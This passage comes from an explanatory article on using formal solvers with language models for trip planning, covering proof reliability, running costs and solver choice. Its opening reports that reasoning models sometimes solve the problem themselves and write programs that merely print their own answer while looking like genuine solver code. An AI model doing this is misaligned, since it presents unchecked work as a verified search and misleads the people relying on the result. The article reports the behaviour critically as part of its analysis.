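Conversely, a model that is supposed to leave the search to a solver may work out the answer itself. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* examined 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models to write programs for such problems. In 85% of them, the model at least partly solved the problem in its reasoning before writing the program, and this solving used 24% of all reasoning tokens. Most of the programs then computed the answer again. But of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 used decisions from the model's reasoning, and 47 of these only printed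 its answer.

A program that only prints the answer the model has already reasoned out doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct, even if it looks like solver code. When the model's answer was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed it was right, compared with 32% of the 84 programs that searched independently. When the model's answer was right, both kinds of program passed the usual tests, so accuracy figures alone don't distinguish them.

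Hiding the numbers from the model was an effective remedy. For the trip, the model would see names such as `FARE1` and `RATE1` instead of $520 and $150, and the program would receive the prices only when it ran. The model would have to write the cost equation because it couldn't work out which trip was cheapest. Hiding the numbers removed 97% of the tokens used on solving without reducing accuracy. Warning the model not to solve the problem removed far fewer.

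### What is a proof worth?

Even if a model has a high average score, a traveller can't be sure that a particular answer is right. GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly reported about 6 of the 744 solvable problems (0.8%) as impossible. These errors mattered little in the test because a quarter of the problems were impossible. But if only 1 in 100 requests were impossible and the error rates stayed the same, then out of 10,000 requests the model would correctly call about 100 impossible and wrongly call about 80 others impossible. Nearly half of its reports that no trip exists would be wrong.

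Weaker systems make the opposite mistake. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), systems using models such as GPT-4o recognised unsolvable tasks in only 32 of 360 runs. They wrongly claimed that no plan existed in 1 of 1,440 runs on solvable tasks, because they nearly always attempted a plan.

A solver's proof gives the same assurance for every request, whether the encoding has five constraints or 500. An error in the encoding doesn't always make the proof worthless, either. What matters is the direction of the error:

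| Solver's result | If the encoding lacks a constraint | If the encoding has an invented constraint |
|---|---|---|
| A plan | The plan may break the request | The plan still meets the request |
| Proof that no plan exists | The proof still holds | A plan may exist |
| Proof that a plan is the cheapest | The plan may break the request | A cheaper plan may exist |

If the model forgets the museum, for example, the $900 limit, the non-stop flight and the four-star hotel still conflict, and adding the museum back can't resolve that. To trust a proof of impossibility, a person therefore needs to check only the core and the facts behind it, which isn't possible when a model just states that it found no plan.

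A proof that a plan is the cheapest depends on more of the encoding. Suppose the traveller wants the cheapest trip that arrives by noon, and the model invents a four-star requirement. The solver correctly proves that $760 is the lowest price under that encoding, but the three-star trip costs $580, so the proof would give the traveller false confidence in a plan that costs $180 too much. Wrong background facts, such as a mistyped fare, can undermine any of the three results.

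### Running costs

The solver route needs at least one model call to write the encoding, and often more to repair it and check the translation. It can still use fewer tokens than planning directly, because some ways of improving a direct plan use many tokens. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, having the model criticise and revise its plan took about five times as many tokens as a direct answer, and a method that explores many partial plans took about 22 times as many. These methods didn't improve results enough to justify the extra tokens.

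A fixed encoding saves more work, because each new request needs only a short model call and the solver uses almost no compute on a typical trip. An assistant that writes a new encoding for every conversation must also check it each time.

Solver time is harder to predict. Mantenoglou and colleagues found that their software generated a problem, worked out its shortest plan and checked an answer about ten times faster than the models solved it. But worst-case solving time grows exponentially, and a small change can make an easy problem hard. Jiang and colleagues allowed their planner 30 minutes and 30 GB of memory per problem. Thirty minutes is far too long for someone waiting in a chat window, and a few requests in the travel experiment by Hao and colleagues ran out of time even with a limit that long.

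If the solver times out or returns "unknown", the program must not tell the user that the trip is impossible. It can instead get a plan from the language model and check it against the constraints. If the plan passes, the traveller gets a usable trip, though not necessarily the cheapest one. If no plan passes, the program should report that the search was inconclusive.

### SMT is not always the right solver

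Sometimes a solver is slow because it is the wrong kind for the problem. For example, a person sees at once that 21 travellers can't each have their own room in a hotel with 20 rooms. But if the true/false clauses state only that each traveller has a room and that no two travellers share one, a standard SAT solver may need time that grows exponentially with the number of rooms. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the basic type of proof these solvers build is exponentially long for this problem. An integer programming solver can add up the limit of one traveller per room and find that at most 20 travellers fit.

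**Integer programming** suits problems with many quantities, linear limits and a cost to minimise, such as shipping coffee beans. The solver first allows fractional values, which makes the problem much easier and gives a bound on the best possible result. Suppose a traveller has 10 free hours and a choice of three tours:

| Tour | Hours | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 60 points |
| B | 5 | 45 points |
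| C | 5 | 45 points |

If fractions of a tour were possible, the best choice would be all of A and four-fifths of B, for 60 + 36 = 96 points, so no plan of whole tours can score higher. Tours B and C give 90 points, so even if the solver stopped here, the traveller would know that this plan is within 6 points of the best. Z3's `Optimize` can also find the best plan, but integer programming solvers are built around such bounds and usually do better on large problems of this kind. Integer programming solvers normally calculate with rounded decimals, so an exact SMT solver is safer where a tiny error matters.

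If every quantity can be fractional, as with amounts of liquid, the problem is a linear program, which solvers handle quickly even when it is large. *Means-Ends Analysis Helps LLMs Plan in Continuous-State Domains* (2026) uses a linear program to confirm that each of its test problems has a solution. With three attempts and step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 95.6% of the problems labelled linear but only 64.2% of those labelled nonlinear. Planning from the differences between the current state and the goal raised the nonlinear score to 96.2%, so better prompting can also close much of the gap.

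**Constraint programming** suits rosters, timetables and machine schedules. Its languages have ready-made constraints, such as "these tasks must not overlap" and "these values must all differ", with special solving methods for each. A language model can write one "no overlap" constraint instead of thousands of comparisons between pairs of tasks, which leaves fewer places for a translation error. Sharma and Sharma used CP-SAT, the constraint programming solver in OR-Tools, to check the reference answers for their schedules.

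**SMT** works best when constraints combine logical rules with exact arithmetic, text or other types of data, as in refund policies and tests of whether two translations are equivalent. It also supports labelled constraints and cores directly. For long sequences of actions, a **planner** that reads PDDL is usually better than any of these. A library such as CPMpy lets a program try several solvers on one encoding.

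### Which approach for which problem?

| Problem | Better choice |
|---|---|
| A few options and clear limits, such as the three-night trip | The model alone, with a simple program to check prices and times |
| Mostly matters of taste, such as "somewhere relaxing" | The model alone, because an encoding would have to invent the criteria |
| The same type of request many times a day | A tested encoding, with the model filling in the values |
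| Many limits that affect one another, such as a hospital roster | A constraint or integer programming solver |
| A refusal or a "lowest price" claim that someone must be able to defend | A solver, with a check of the encoding |
| A very large problem where a good plan is enough | An agent that writes its own search program, with a separate checker |

A service can also have the model answer first, test its plan with a simple checker, and run the solver only if the plan fails or the model labels the request impossible. With GPT-6.1 Sol's error rates and 1 impossible request in 100, the solver would run for fewer than 3% of requests. This order suits travellers who want an acceptable trip, but finding the cheapest one requires running the solver every time, because the checker would accept a $760 trip even if a $580 one existed.
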